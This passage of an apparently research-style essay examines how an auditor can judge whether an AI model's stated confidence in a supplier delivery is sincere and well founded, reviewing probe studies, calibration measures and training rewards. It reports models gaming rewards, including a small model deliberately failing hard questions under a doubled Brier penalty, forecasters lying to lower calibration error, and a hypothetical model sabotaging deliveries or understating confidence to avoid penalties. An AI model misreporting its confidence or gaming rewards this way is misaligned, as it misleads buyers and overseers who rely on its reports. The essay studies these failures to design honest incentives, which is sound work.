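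| What remains of | Predicting whether the model stands by its answer | Predicting whether the answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Token probabilities | 0.63 | 0.69 |

Stated confidence therefore improves on token probabilities in predicting what the model will do, but not in predicting whether its answer is correct. Kumaran concludes that it is better understood as a readiness to commit to an answer than as a noisy estimate of correctness.

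The model's activations are consistent with this. Probes on Gemma 4 31B were trained on activations from just after the answer, before the model had seen the option of saying "I don't know". They predicted whether it would later choose that option with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted correctness with only 0.66. Steering the model towards low confidence, along a direction specific to stated confidence, also made it withhold more answers.

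I would not, however, read this as evidence of insincerity. — 

A mistaken belief would produce the same pattern. If a model counts the supplier's inspection twice, the mistake raises its stated confidence and makes it more likely to stand by its answer, but doesn't make the delivery more likely to be on time. Kumaran accepts that a subjective estimate can be badly calibrated and still count as confidence. A number that matches the model's later behaviour is at most a sign of sincerity, not a sign that the evidence supports the number.

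*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) provides evidence for the same conclusion. It infers a model's belief about each case from many of the model's responses, then measures how much of that belief's predictive power a single stated probability retains. The share was over 90% for the best models and much lower for weak ones.

### Whether the two accounts conflict

The two papers agree on where the number comes from. Kumaran's later paper builds on the storage experiments and reads the activations at the same place, just after the answer. But the earlier paper describes the stored state as an evaluation of the answer's quality, while the later one describes it as a readiness to stand by the answer. The steering, patching and swap experiments are compatible with both descriptions, because they measured changes in stated confidence, not accuracy. The later paper compared the number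 with correctness directly, so it is the better guide to what the number measures.

In a third study, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) trained probes on activations at the last token before Gemma 3 27B answered multiple-choice questions. These activations explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence and 58% of the variance in rescaled token probabilities. The researchers conclude that both measures partly reflect a richer internal state. This is harder to reconcile with the storage experiments, in which altering the activations just before the answer had no effect on stated confidence.

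The tasks differed, since a model answering a multiple-choice question has already seen the possible answers. A probe can also find information that the stated number doesn't depend on. In the storage experiments, probes could read confidence from the token after the line break, even though steering there had no effect. An auditor who gets a probe reading of 0.67 therefore still has to show that the model uses the information behind it.

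Token probabilities could also count as the model's confidence. In the third study, steering the model along a direction based on them changed how often it declined to answer from 66.5% to 7.0%. Stated confidence and token probabilities correlated at only 0.3 to 0.4, and each helped predict when a model would decline, even after accounting for the other.

### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

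Miao and Ungar (2026) argue in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* that models contain good information about their own accuracy but fail to report it. They worked with three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each question, they measured how often the model was right in 50 attempts. They trained one probe to predict this accuracy and another to predict stated confidence.

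They then compared the two probes' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity stayed below 0.04 in every layer of Qwen2.5-7B. When they compared ten directions for each quantity, the average angles were 76 to 80 degrees, about what random directions would give.

Probes with perpendicular directions can still give matching readings. If one probe reads only activation h₁ and the other only h₂, their directions are exactly perpendicular, but the two readings will agree if h₁ and h₂ rise and fall together across questions. The cosine shows that someone could change one quantity without changing the other, but not that the model's stated confidence is unrelated to its accuracy.

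The relation also depended on the prompt. Miao and Ungar computed a second pair of directions by subtracting average activations, as in steering. The cosine between them reached +0.26 when the prompt asked the model only to rate its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when it also asked the model to solve the problem. Miao and Ungar attribute this to reasoning that interferes with confidence. But their combined prompt asks for the rating first, and they took the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The different request is enough to explain the reversal. An auditor therefore can't assume that a probe trained with one prompt works with another.

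Miao and Ungar could precisely control a model's stated confidence by steering it. On mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B stated an average confidence of 45% without steering, 18% with strong negative steering and 86% with strong positive steering. When they steered each model to state roughly what the accuracy probe predicted, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen.

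This fix is useful, but it relies on a probe trained on questions with known answers. As with the forecasting probe from Sarfati and colleagues, a fair test would use those answers to improve the stated numbers too.

### Components that raise the number

Some of a model's stated confidence may come from components that raise it whatever the answer is. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for these components in two small models with 3 billion parameters each. They took questions a model had answered wrongly, replaced its answer with the right one and asked for its confidence again. In some cases the confidence fell sharply, so the model had been more confident in its own wrong answer than in the right one.

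They used those cases to trace the difference through the network. They measured it as the model's average score for high numbers, such as 80 and 90, just before it wrote its confidence, minus its average score for low numbers, such as 10 and 20. Removing 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, cut this measure by 74% to 79%. Mostly the same components mattered on three sets of questions, and they responded to the model's chosen answer largely regardless of whether it was right.

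The researchers point out that their measure tracks the model's stated confidence, not its real uncertainty. They also chose cases in which the model favoured its own mistake, so the components they found may matter less in other cases.

Weakening the components improved calibration on all the questions, including those the model had answered correctly. On one set, steering lowered Llama's ECE from 0.570 to 0.020 and its Brier score from 0.495 to 0.161. The ECE may overstate the improvement, because a model that is right 20% of the time would get an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.16 just by stating 0.20 every time.

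An auditor could replay the supplier file with such components weakened and check whether the stated confidence falls from 0.80 to 0.67. Because the intervention might lower every number by 0.13, the auditor would also have to run a file whose letters rest on two separate inspections, where 0.80 is right. The drop on the supplier file would be evidence of an error about the shared inspection only if the confidence on the second file stayed near 0.80.

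### How far the signals agree

Across many models, the signals agree poorly on individual questions. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with token probabilities in 30 open models on eight tasks with fixed options. The average correlation was 0.135, so one signal explains about 2% of the variance in the other. Averaging hid this weak agreement: the correlation rose to 0.48 when the researchers compared mean confidence across models, tasks and prompts.

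One reason a model's stated confidence may not match its internal signals is that many models state nearly the same number every time. If a model always answers 9 out of 10, its answers can't reflect differences in those signals between cases. Praise, criticism and irrelevant remarks in the prompt also raised stated confidence and weakened its link to token probabilities. Telling the model to base its confidence on its internal probabilities didn't significantly help. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most benchmarks use only one prompt wording, so they can't detect the effects of wording.

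For free-form answers, Zhang and colleagues used semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning so that "on time" and "punctually" count as one. Entropy usually weights each group by its probability:

semantic entropy = −(p₁ × ln p₁ + p₂ × ln p₂ + …)

Weighting each meaning's −ln p by its probability p gives 0.69 for an even split between two meanings and 0.50 for an 80–20 split, which is less uncertain. The formula in the paper averages −ln p over the groups without weights, so the even split still gets 0.69 but the 80–20 split gets 0.92, as if it were more uncertain. An auditor should use the weighted version.

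Even probes on the same model can differ a lot. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tested Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 trivia questions. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, barely better than guessing, while the spread of probabilities for the first token had an AUROC of 0.701. Probes ranged from 0.619 to 0.837, depending on the layer and token they read. A score based on ten repeated answers reached 0.999, but it counted how many of the ten were correct, so nobody could calculate it for the supplier before the delivery date.

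Token probabilities aren't a fixed standard for judging stated confidence either. When Kumaran tested reasoning models, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than token probabilities did in four of seven comparisons. Once a model has written out its reasoning, it often assigns one answer token a probability close to 1, and most of the uncertainty lies in the reasoning before it.

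### Decoded beliefs and actions

Games let researchers compare a model's statements, a probe's readings and the model's actions. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026), three open models played games with hidden information, such as an opponent's card or strategy. The researchers asked the models about the hidden facts and trained probes to predict the same facts. The probes were more accurate than the models' answers in four of five tests.

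A probe might do the inference itself, using facts about the game that the activations merely copy from the prompt. Sobotka and colleagues checked this by training an equally simple predictor on those raw facts. It did almost as well as the probe at predicting an opponent's strategy, which requires little more than counting past moves. For harder quantities it stayed near chance, so the models must have done some of the inference.

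The models used this information poorly. When the researchers steered activations towards a different belief about the opponent's strategy, play moved towards the matching behaviour in about 70% of trials, against 50% by chance. In the simplest games, choosing the best move for the decoded belief would have scored higher than the model's own play about 95% of the time. The same was true of stated beliefs.

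So a probe can be more accurate than the stated number and still not describe what the model acts on. Sobotka and colleagues define an internal belief as the most accurate information a simple probe can extract when the model chooses its move, which isn't what philosophers usually mean by belief. The decoded beliefs roughly followed Bayes' theorem in early rounds, but less closely as the games went on. An internal reading could therefore double count evidence, just as a stated number can.

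### What one reading is worth

Suppose the model states a confidence of 0.80 for the supplier, gives "yes" a token probability of 0.94 and answers "yes" in all twenty replays, while a probe gives 0.67. None of these studies provides a rule for deciding which number is the model's belief. The 0.67 matches what the file supports, but an auditor who prefers it for that reason is assuming that the model's belief matches the evidence, which the audit has yet to show.

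The probe's reading is also an estimate, and nobody has checked it for this file. The probe's good record is an average over many outcomes, and a probe that does well on average can still be wrong in individual cases, just as stated numbers can.

How strongly would a reading of 0.67 suggest that a stated 0.80 was insincere? Suppose the probe's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the model's internal estimate is really 0.80, the reading is 1.3 standard deviations too low. If the estimate is 0.67, the reading is exact. The likelihood ratio in favour of 0.67 is

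e^(1.3² ÷ 2) = 2.3

This raises a 10% suspicion to about 21%. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the ratio would be 29 and the suspicion would rise to 77%. The result depends almost entirely on the size of the probe's errors. Measuring those errors would require a better way to read the internal estimate. Repeating the replay doesn't help if the probe makes the same error each time.

A more basic problem with training on outcomes is that the probe can learn to predict late deliveries itself. Orders whose files contain matching inspection dates arrive late more often. A probe trained on thousands of orders could learn to lower its reading whenever the activations encode matching dates, even if the model still counts both letters in full. The 0.67 would then come from the probe's training, and the auditor could conclude only that the activations encoded the dates, not that the model ever estimated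 0.67.

Probes can go wrong in other ways too:

- They may measure something close to belief. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood, although they worked well on other data sets.
- They may be badly calibrated themselves. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) attributes one mismatch between probe and behaviour to the probe, not the model.
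- They may fail on new material. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) cites earlier work in which fixed probes generalized poorly.

Sometimes no linear probe can distinguish a model's beliefs from its predictions of the next token. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) includes a process in which beliefs about the process's hidden state and predictions of the next token are linearly equivalent, so a linear probe that can read one can read the other equally well. An auditor could have the same difficulty telling a model's estimate of on-time delivery from its prediction of the number that usually follows such a file.

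A probe also stops being an independent check if a developer trains the model's stated confidence to match it. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* trains models this way, using a calibrated probe's readings as the target. The stated confidence should then agree with the probe even when the probe is wrong.

For most commercial models, the auditor can't make these comparisons. Sobotka and colleagues note that the APIs of closed models such as GPT-5 don't provide activations, and many don't provide token probabilities either. The provider could run a probe and store its reading with the record, but the buyer would have to trust the provider's choice of probe, layer and training data. Without a stored reading, the auditor can follow Zhang and colleagues' recommendation to test the stated confidence on similar cases with known answers before relying on it.

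### What a large gap justifies

A large gap between signals is a good reason to look at a case more closely. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when stated confidence is high and internal confidence is low, the user should flag the case, decline to act, rerank the answers or sample more of them. The user can do any of these without deciding which signal is the model's belief.

The auditor first has to know how large a gap is normal. If the model's stated confidence usually exceeds its probe reading by 0.12, a gap of 0.13 for the supplier is normal. The auditor should also check that large gaps predict errors. Suppose the records hold 400 other files for which the model stated 0.80. In 300 of them the probe reading was close to that, and 255 orders (85%) arrived on time. In the other 100 the probe reading was at least 0.10 lower, and 65 orders (65%) arrived on time. A large gap would then be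 a tested warning sign, like any other feature that separates reliable files from unreliable ones, but these rates describe groups of files and would not establish the right number for this one.

In the supplier case, the probe's 0.67 and the stated 0.80 fall on opposite sides of the buyer's threshold. If the buyer had seen both numbers before signing, calling the referees would have been worthwhile, and the call might have revealed the shared inspection. An auditor who sees the gap later has reason to compare the letters' dates and to replay the file with one of them changed.

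To accuse the model of deceit, an auditor needs more evidence than a gap between the stated number and the probe's reading. It would help to show that the model acts on the lower figure. Suppose the model also plans the buyer's production, and for this order it sets aside an amount of spare stock that makes sense at 0.67 but not at 0.80. Its behaviour would then match the probe's reading rather than the number it gave the buyer. But the games show that models often fail to act on their own stated beliefs, so the auditor would need to see the pattern in many orders before ruling out a simple planning error.

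## Rewarding honest numbers in advance

It takes a lot of evidence to show that a model stated a number it didn't believe. The auditor's job is easier if the model had nothing to gain from misreporting. Suppose training rewarded the model most for stating its own estimate, and an auditor finds that it stated 0.80 confidence when the file supports 0.67. The model is then more likely to have misread the file than to have lied, so the auditor can check for a misreading first.

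### Why the Brier score makes honesty the best policy

Suppose the model's credence in on-time delivery is p and it reports r. Its Brier score will be (1 − r)² if the order is on time and r² if it is late, so the model expects

expected loss = p × (1 − r)² + (1 − p) × r²

Multiplying this out and regrouping the terms gives the formula from the section on testing against outcomes, with the model's credence in place of the right probability:

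expected loss = (r − p)² + p × (1 − p)

The second term doesn't contain the report r, so the model can't change that term. The first term is zero when r equals p and positive otherwise. The Brier score is therefore proper, and a dishonest report raises the expected penalty by (r − p)².

Stating 0.80 with a credence of two in three adds only 0.018 to the expected Brier score, as calculated earlier. A provider who earns a commission on signed orders needs to state only 0.75, because the buyer signs at that level. Raising 0.67 to 0.75 adds just (1/12)², or 0.007. If the commission is €500, honesty pays better only when each point of Brier score is worth more than 144 × €500, or €72,000. At that rate, a provider who honestly stated 0.67 would owe €32,000 if the order then came late, and it's hard to imagine anyone agreeing to that.

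The proof also applies to whatever credence a model has, even one the evidence doesn't support. If a model counts the inspection twice and ends up with a credence of 0.80, stating 0.80 still maximizes its expected score as calculated from that credence. A proper score can lead a model to report its credence honestly, but the evidence will support that number only if training on many outcomes also corrects how the model reads files.

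### Grading that rewards guessing

Much of the training that teaches models to reason does not reward honesty. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes higher-reward responses more likely. A right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore gets 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" gets 0, so the model should always guess.

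Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, measured this effect in Qwen3-8B. As they trained it on mathematics problems, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its confidence became almost the same for every answer. On a set of competition problems, the part of its calibration error due to overconfidence grew from 0.312 to 0.362. Accuracy is highest when the model puts all its probability on correct responses. They argue this for a single correct response, but spreading the probability over several would score just as well. Either way, the reward favors certainty, and the model becomes more certain even on questions it gets wrong.

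Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that right-or-wrong grading encourages models to guess, and they suggest a different exam. According to *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the examiner announces a threshold t, then gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for no answer and −t ÷ (1 − t) for a wrong one. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. At two-thirds confidence, a model's expected score from answering is 2/3 − 3 × 1/3 = −1/3, so it should decline.

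This rule would offset the provider's commission much better than the Brier score would. Recommending the supplier at a credence of 0.67 loses a third of a point on average, so €1,500 per point is enough to offset the €500 commission. A late order after a recommendation would then cost €4,500. However, the rule protects only buyers whose threshold is near 0.75, because it gives the model no reason to distinguish a 0.20 supplier from a 0.70 one.

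### Training a model with a scoring rule

The best-known attempt to put honesty into the reward itself comes from MIT. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model reason, answer and state a confidence c, and then subtract the Brier score from the usual reward for correctness:

right answer: 1 − (1 − c)²

wrong answer: −c²

If a model has a chance p of being right and reports p as its confidence, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model gets a higher reward by giving its best answer as well as by reporting its confidence honestly. Damani and colleagues report that ordinary reinforcement learning harmed calibration, while their reward improved it substantially and kept accuracy high, including on types of questions not used in training.

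The exam with thresholds gives the same reward. If the examiner uses every threshold from 0 to 1, gives threshold t a weight of 2 × (1 − t) and adds up the results, the total exactly matches the reward given by the pair of formulas above. Tan and colleagues prove that any non-negative, continuous weights give a reward under which honesty is a best policy, provided the total stays finite.

The reward must include correctness. Under the Brier score alone, a model that honestly reports its probability p of being correct has an expected reward of −p × (1 − p), which is −0.22 when p is two in three. It could get a perfect 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating a confidence of 0. Keeping the correctness part but doubling the Brier penalty creates a milder version of this problem. The honest model's expected reward is then p × (2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half,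 so it does better on hard questions by failing on purpose.

Tan and colleagues tested whether models find these loopholes. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model, with different rewards and measured how often each version was right. For the HotpotQA variant below, they randomly removed two source passages from each question, sometimes including ones the model needed.

| Reward | HotpotQA variant, easy | HotpotQA variant, hard | DeepMath, hard | BigMath, hard |
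|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 41.9% | 32.3% |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 63.2% | 20.3% | 39.8% | 31.2% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 31.9% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On the HotpotQA variant, doubling the penalty cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as expected if the model gave up where it expected to fail. Some of its answers were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The model gave up on nearly every DeepMath question but hardly any BigMath questions, although it got only a third of the hard BigMath questions right and would have earned more reward by giving up on them. A developer can use the theory to work out which behaviour earns the most reward, but not to predict whether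 a particular training run will produce it.

A reward gives a model no reason to fail on purpose if the best expected reward always rises with the chance of being right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) instead attributes the safety of the MIT reward to the Brier score being bounded, unlike the logarithmic score. Boundedness can't be the whole explanation, because twice the Brier score is bounded too, and the model gamed it. Tan and colleagues also construct a reward that gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. This reward has no lower limit, yet a model never gains by failing on purpose.

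Rewards that pass this test still differ in how heavily they penalize overconfidence relative to underconfidence. The Brier version treats the two alike, while others penalize one less, and the trained models mostly erred in the direction their reward penalized less. Two providers could both truthfully say that they trained for honest confidence and still sell models with opposite biases, so an auditor should ask for the reward formula.

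### Separating the answer from the confidence

Ma and colleagues think it is a mistake to use a single reward to make a model both more accurate and less overconfident. Suppose some of a model's responses have a stated confidence of 0.95 and are right 70% of the time, while others have a stated confidence of 0.60 and are right 50% of the time. Training for accuracy makes the first kind more common, which raises average confidence. Training against overconfidence makes the second kind more common, which lowers accuracy. They prove that the two goals conflict in this way whenever a model is overconfident and its more confident responses tend to be right more often.

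The DCPO method has the model finish its answer before it states a confidence. The reward for correctness then changes only how the model writes the reasoning and answer, and the reward for calibration changes only how it writes the confidence. On five mathematics tests, Qwen3-8B trained this way was as accurate as with ordinary reinforcement learning and 4.3% more accurate than with the MIT reward. The training reduced its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.435 to 0.128.

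The size of the conflict is in dispute. In the table above, subtracting the Brier score lowered accuracy by at most about two percentage points, on a smaller model and different questions. *Beyond Binary Rewards* also reports no serious loss of accuracy.

DCPO also has a weakness, which Tan and colleagues point out. It bases the reward for confidence on its absolute distance from accuracy, which isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose the model is two-thirds sure and the trainer compares its number with a single result. Stating 0.67 gives an average distance of 0.44, but stating 1.00 gives 0.33, so the model earns more reward by exaggerating.

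DCPO reduces this problem by having the model attempt each question several times and using the share of right answers as part of the target. If the model gets a question right two times in three, the share from eight attempts is typically within about 0.17 of that rate, whereas a single result is always 0 or 1.

This remedy works for mathematics but not for forecasting the supplier's delivery, because the order arrives only once. If the model forecasts "on time" in all eight attempts, all eight are right or all eight are wrong, so the share of correct attempts is again 0 or 1. A developer training a model to forecast deliveries would therefore be safer with a proper scoring rule.

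### When a calibration test rewards a lie

Writing a limit on calibration error into a buyer's contract can backfire, because a forecaster can often lower its measured error by lying.

Suppose a model correctly estimates that one order has a 0.60 chance of arriving on time and another has a 0.40 chance. If it reports those probabilities, each falls in its own confidence bin, and the gap between probability and outcome averages 0.48. If it reports 0.50 for both, they share a bin. The gap is then zero when exactly one order is on time, which happens 52% of the time, and 0.50 otherwise.

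| Numbers stated | Expected ECE | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.40 (honest) | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

The lie halves the expected ECE, though it throws away what the model knew. The Brier score still favours honesty.

More data may not stop expected calibration error (ECE) from favouring dishonest forecasts. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) describes a forecaster whose true probabilities are all different and lie between 1/3 and 2/3. If every distinct number counts as its own bin, reporting those probabilities honestly gives an ECE of at least 1/3 however many cases there are, while stating 0.50 every time gives an error that shrinks towards zero as cases are added. Wide bins would help in this example, but Hartline and colleagues show that replacing every forecast with the overall average never raises the error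 on any calibration measure known before theirs, whatever the outcomes.

A forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast can misreport more deliberately. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with events in groups of three. If the events are deliveries, the first order in each group has an even chance of being on time, the second is certain to be late and the third is certain to be on time. An honest forecaster gives on-time probabilities of 0.50, 0 and 1. Over 100 groups, the number of first orders that arrive on time will usually differ from 50 by a few, and this difference counts as calibration error.

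A strategic forecaster also starts with 0.50. If the first order is on time, the forecaster gives 0.50 again for the second, which it knows will be late. If the first order is late, it gives 0.50 for the third, which it knows will be on time. Either way, the 0.50 bin holds one late order and one on-time order, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. Its average Brier score is 0.167, twice the honest forecaster's 0.083.

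The gap can appear even when every event has the same known chance. Haghtalab and colleagues cite a result by Qiao and Zheng about the distance from calibration, which is the total amount the forecasts would have to change to be perfectly calibrated. For an honest forecaster, this distance grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of events, so 10,000 times as many events make it about 100 times as large. For a forecaster who adjusts each number to cancel earlier bad luck, it can grow far more slowly, roughly like a power of the logarithm of the number of events.

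Haghtalab and colleagues fix most of this problem by including each case in the test with probability one half and averaging over all such selections. The strategic forecaster can no longer cancel an error reliably, because the selection may include the coin flip but not the case meant to offset it. Under their measure, an honest forecaster's expected error is at most a constant multiple of the lowest that anyone could achieve, so a forecaster can still gain a little by lying.

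The measure also gives no guarantee to people who act on the forecasts. Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, prove that this is partly unavoidable. Any measure that gives accurate forecasts a low error and limits how much anyone can lose by following the forecasts instead of a constant one must reward lying in some situations. The conflict largely disappears if the true probabilities contain a little random noise, and for that case they construct a measure that approximately achieves both honest forecasting and limited losses.

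Hartline and colleagues found a measure that completely removes the reward for lying when the forecaster states all its numbers before seeing any outcomes. The measure splits the forecasts into two bins at a point between 0 and 1. In each bin, it subtracts the number of events that happened from the sum of the forecasts and squares the difference. It then adds the two squares, divides by the square of the total number of forecasts, and averages the result over all possible splitting points.

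This works because the measure never divides by the size of a bin. For independent events, the expected result is a penalty for bias, which is zero for honest forecasts, plus a chance term that doesn't depend on the forecasts. In the example with two orders, the honest numbers no longer do worse than the pair of 0.50s, but they only tie at 0.12 because the errors in the two 0.50s cancel exactly. When the orders are a random sample from a larger population, honest forecasts are strictly best.

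With a single order, one of the two bins is empty and the formula reduces to (r − y)², the ordinary Brier score. The new measure therefore helps a buyer who writes a contract covering many orders, but gives the auditor of one order nothing beyond the Brier score.

### What people do when honesty pays

Economists have used proper scores on people for decades, and the results suggest that proving honesty earns the best expected score doesn't guarantee honest reports. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) told students the true probability so that the researchers could check every report. A computer picked a red or a blue urn, and the screen showed the chance of red, for example 8 in 10. The students then had to state that chance.

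The reward was a chance of winning $8, based on the Brier score. A student who reported a probability r that the urn was red won with probability 1 − (1 − r)² if it was red and 1 − r² if it was blue. Because the report affected the chance of winning and not the size of the prize, risk-averse students had no reason to misreport their probability. The instructions also said that the most accurate guess gave the best chance of winning.

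When the screen showed how each report affected the chance of winning, 41.5% of reports were false, and those were off by 0.167 on average. Only 15% of students gave the true number in all ten rounds. When the researchers removed these figures but still told students that honesty was best, false reports fell to 21.7%, and 50% of students were truthful in every round. A third group started without the figures but saw their chance of winning after each round. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

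The false reports in the first group leaned towards 50%, partly because a false report loses little money. When the true chance is 0.80, someone who reports it honestly wins the prize 84% of the time overall, and someone who reports 0.70 wins 83% of the time, an average loss of 8 cents. But the false report raises the chance of winning if the urn is blue from 36% to 51%. One student kept the initial answers at 50% because that gave a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn was used. Providing a calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning for each report reduced the share of false reports only to 32.5%.

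In a replication report on the study, Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025) reanalysed the original data and confirmed the pull towards the centre. That makes an error in the analysis unlikely, but a reanalysis can't show whether other people would behave the same way. In *Replication*, Lehmann (2025) registered a new experiment planned for 140 participants but ended up with eight.

The best new evidence points the other way. Healy and Kagel, in *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, used the same kind of reward but a different screen, where people typed a number instead of clicking on a slider. For a jar with a 60% chance of red, 96.6% of individuals gave the right number, and for a coin flip 84.8% did. Hiding the figures lowered the first rate to 92.1% and raised the second to 93.7%, so it wasn't clearly better. They also had people work in pairs and read the pairs' chats for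 signs of manipulation. Of 61 pairs who saw the figures, eight departed from a belief they had stated. Healy and Kagel suspect that the slider and the small display of the true probability caused some of the earlier errors, but they changed too many things at once to be sure.

They also tried a reward that favored lying. The best report for the 60% jar was then 100%, but about 90% of individuals still said 60%. These people seem to have been honest mainly out of habit or a dislike of lying, so their honesty under the proper score is weak evidence that the score caused it.

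Training is different because it changes a model directly, whether or not the model understands the formula. The small Qwen model exploited loopholes far more thoroughly in training than Healy and Kagel's volunteers did. Describing a score in a model's prompt is closer to the human experiments, and in the urn game described earlier, one model given a score without feedback stayed at 0.5. An auditor should therefore give more weight to what a provider rewarded in training than to a line in the prompt promising points for honesty.

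### Letting the buyer bet against the number

*Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions* (Zhao and Ermon, 2021) proposes a way to protect people who rely on a stated probability, without trying to make each probability correct. Its premise is that anyone who states a probability should be willing to accept bets that are fair at that probability. The person relying on it can then use such a bet as insurance.

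Suppose an on-time order earns the buyer €10,000 and a late one costs €30,000, which makes 0.75 the break-even point. At the stated 0.80, the buyer expects 0.80 × €10,000 − 0.20 × €30,000 = €2,000. The difference between the two outcomes is €40,000, and the buyer bets that amount on a late delivery:

on time: the buyer pays the provider 0.20 × €40,000 = €8,000 and keeps €2,000

late: the provider pays the buyer 0.80 × €40,000 = €32,000, which leaves €2,000

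In both cases the buyer gets the €2,000 that the forecast promised, so only the provider still has to care whether 0.80 was right. If the right number was two in three, the provider's expected loss on this bet is €40,000 × (0.80 − 2/3), or about €5,300. The order actually came late, so the provider would have paid €32,000.

This also makes exaggeration much more expensive than the Brier score does, because the cost is proportional to the size of the exaggeration rather than to its square. Raising 0.67 to 0.75 to get the order signed would cost the provider about €3,300 on average, far more than the €500 commission.

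The bet doesn't ensure that every stated probability is honest, though. If the right probability is 0.95, a provider who states 0.80 still gets the signature and expects to earn €6,000 from the insurance. In Zhao and Ermon's scheme, customers may bet on either side, so a buyer could punish this by betting on an on-time delivery, but only if they knew from another source that 0.80 was too low.

Customers with inside knowledge can also exploit the provider. A buyer who has heard that the factory is on strike could bet on a late delivery without placing an order at all. To protect against this, the forecaster states a margin along with each probability and deducts the margin times the stake from every payout. With 0.80 ± 0.05, the buyer would pay €2,000 more or receive €2,000 less, and would end up with exactly zero either way. An algorithm widens the margins when the forecaster has been losing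 money and narrows them when it has been winning.

Zhao and Ermon prove that the forecaster's average loss per bet then approaches zero, whatever the customers do. This can be slow, since a hundred times as many bets makes the guarantee only about three times tighter. The provider pays for a wrong number at first, but if it then widens its margins, later customers bear part of the cost through weaker insurance.

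A test of the scheme used real flight records from 2015 and simulated passengers. In it, an airline that gains from understating delays offered to take bets at its own stated probabilities. Cautious passengers, who had assumed the worst, became willing to fly, and both the airline's revenue and the total benefit rose. How real passengers would respond is less certain. For the auditor, such a contract would settle who pays for the late order, but not whether 0.80 was a fair report.

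### Where the incentives stop

A good reward in training doesn't guarantee that the 0.80 was sound. The reward acts on averages over a training run, and nobody scores most of the numbers a model states once it is in use. Later training may also have rewarded something else, such as signed orders. The auditor can ask the provider for every reward it used and suspect deceit less if those rewards favored honest numbers, but a sincere model could still have counted the inspection twice.

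The proof at the start of this section also relies on the model being unable to affect the delivery. Suppose the same model books the transport. An honest 0.67 gives an expected Brier score of 0.22, but a model that books a truck for the wrong week and states a probability of 0 gets a perfect score. Adding a reward for correctness doesn't help, because "late" would then be the correct answer. The buyer would need to reward punctual deliveries separately, by enough to outweigh the gain from a predictable failure, or have someone other than the forecaster book the truck.

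Even a model that only gives advice affects which orders are placed, because the buyer signs if the model's stated confidence is at least 0.75 and refuses otherwise. If refused orders are never scored, a model that is penalized for its Brier score can avoid every penalty by always stating 0.70, even for a supplier it considers 95% reliable. The buyer can remove this incentive with the random trial orders described earlier, if each trial's score counts for all the refused suppliers it represents.

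## Reaching a verdict on one decision

By now the auditor of the supplier case has four findings. They bear on different standards and differ greatly in strength:

| Finding | Which standard it bears on | How strongly |
|---|---|---|
| The order was late | Which probability of delivery was right, 0.67 or 0.80 | Very weakly: a likelihood ratio of 1.7 in favour of 0.67 |
| The stated number falls from 0.80 to 0.67 when the auditor removes either letter | How the model used the evidence | Strongly, but the fall is a fault only if the letters overlap |
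| Both letters give the date of the same inspection | What the file supported | Decisively |
| A probe gives an internal reading of 0.70 | Whether the number was sincere | Very weakly: a likelihood ratio of 1.6 in favour of an internal estimate of 0.67 |

The last ratio assumes, as before, that the probe's errors have a standard deviation of 0.10. The reading is then 1.0 standard deviations from 0.80 and 0.3 from 0.67, so the ratio is e^((1.0² − 0.3²) ÷ 2) = 1.6. This raises a 10% suspicion to 15%.

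Courts have long had to combine findings like these. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for expert witnesses in England and Wales, includes a scale for putting likelihood ratios into words. On that scale, a finding with a ratio of up to about 3 doesn't help to decide between two accounts, so neither the late delivery nor the probe would help.

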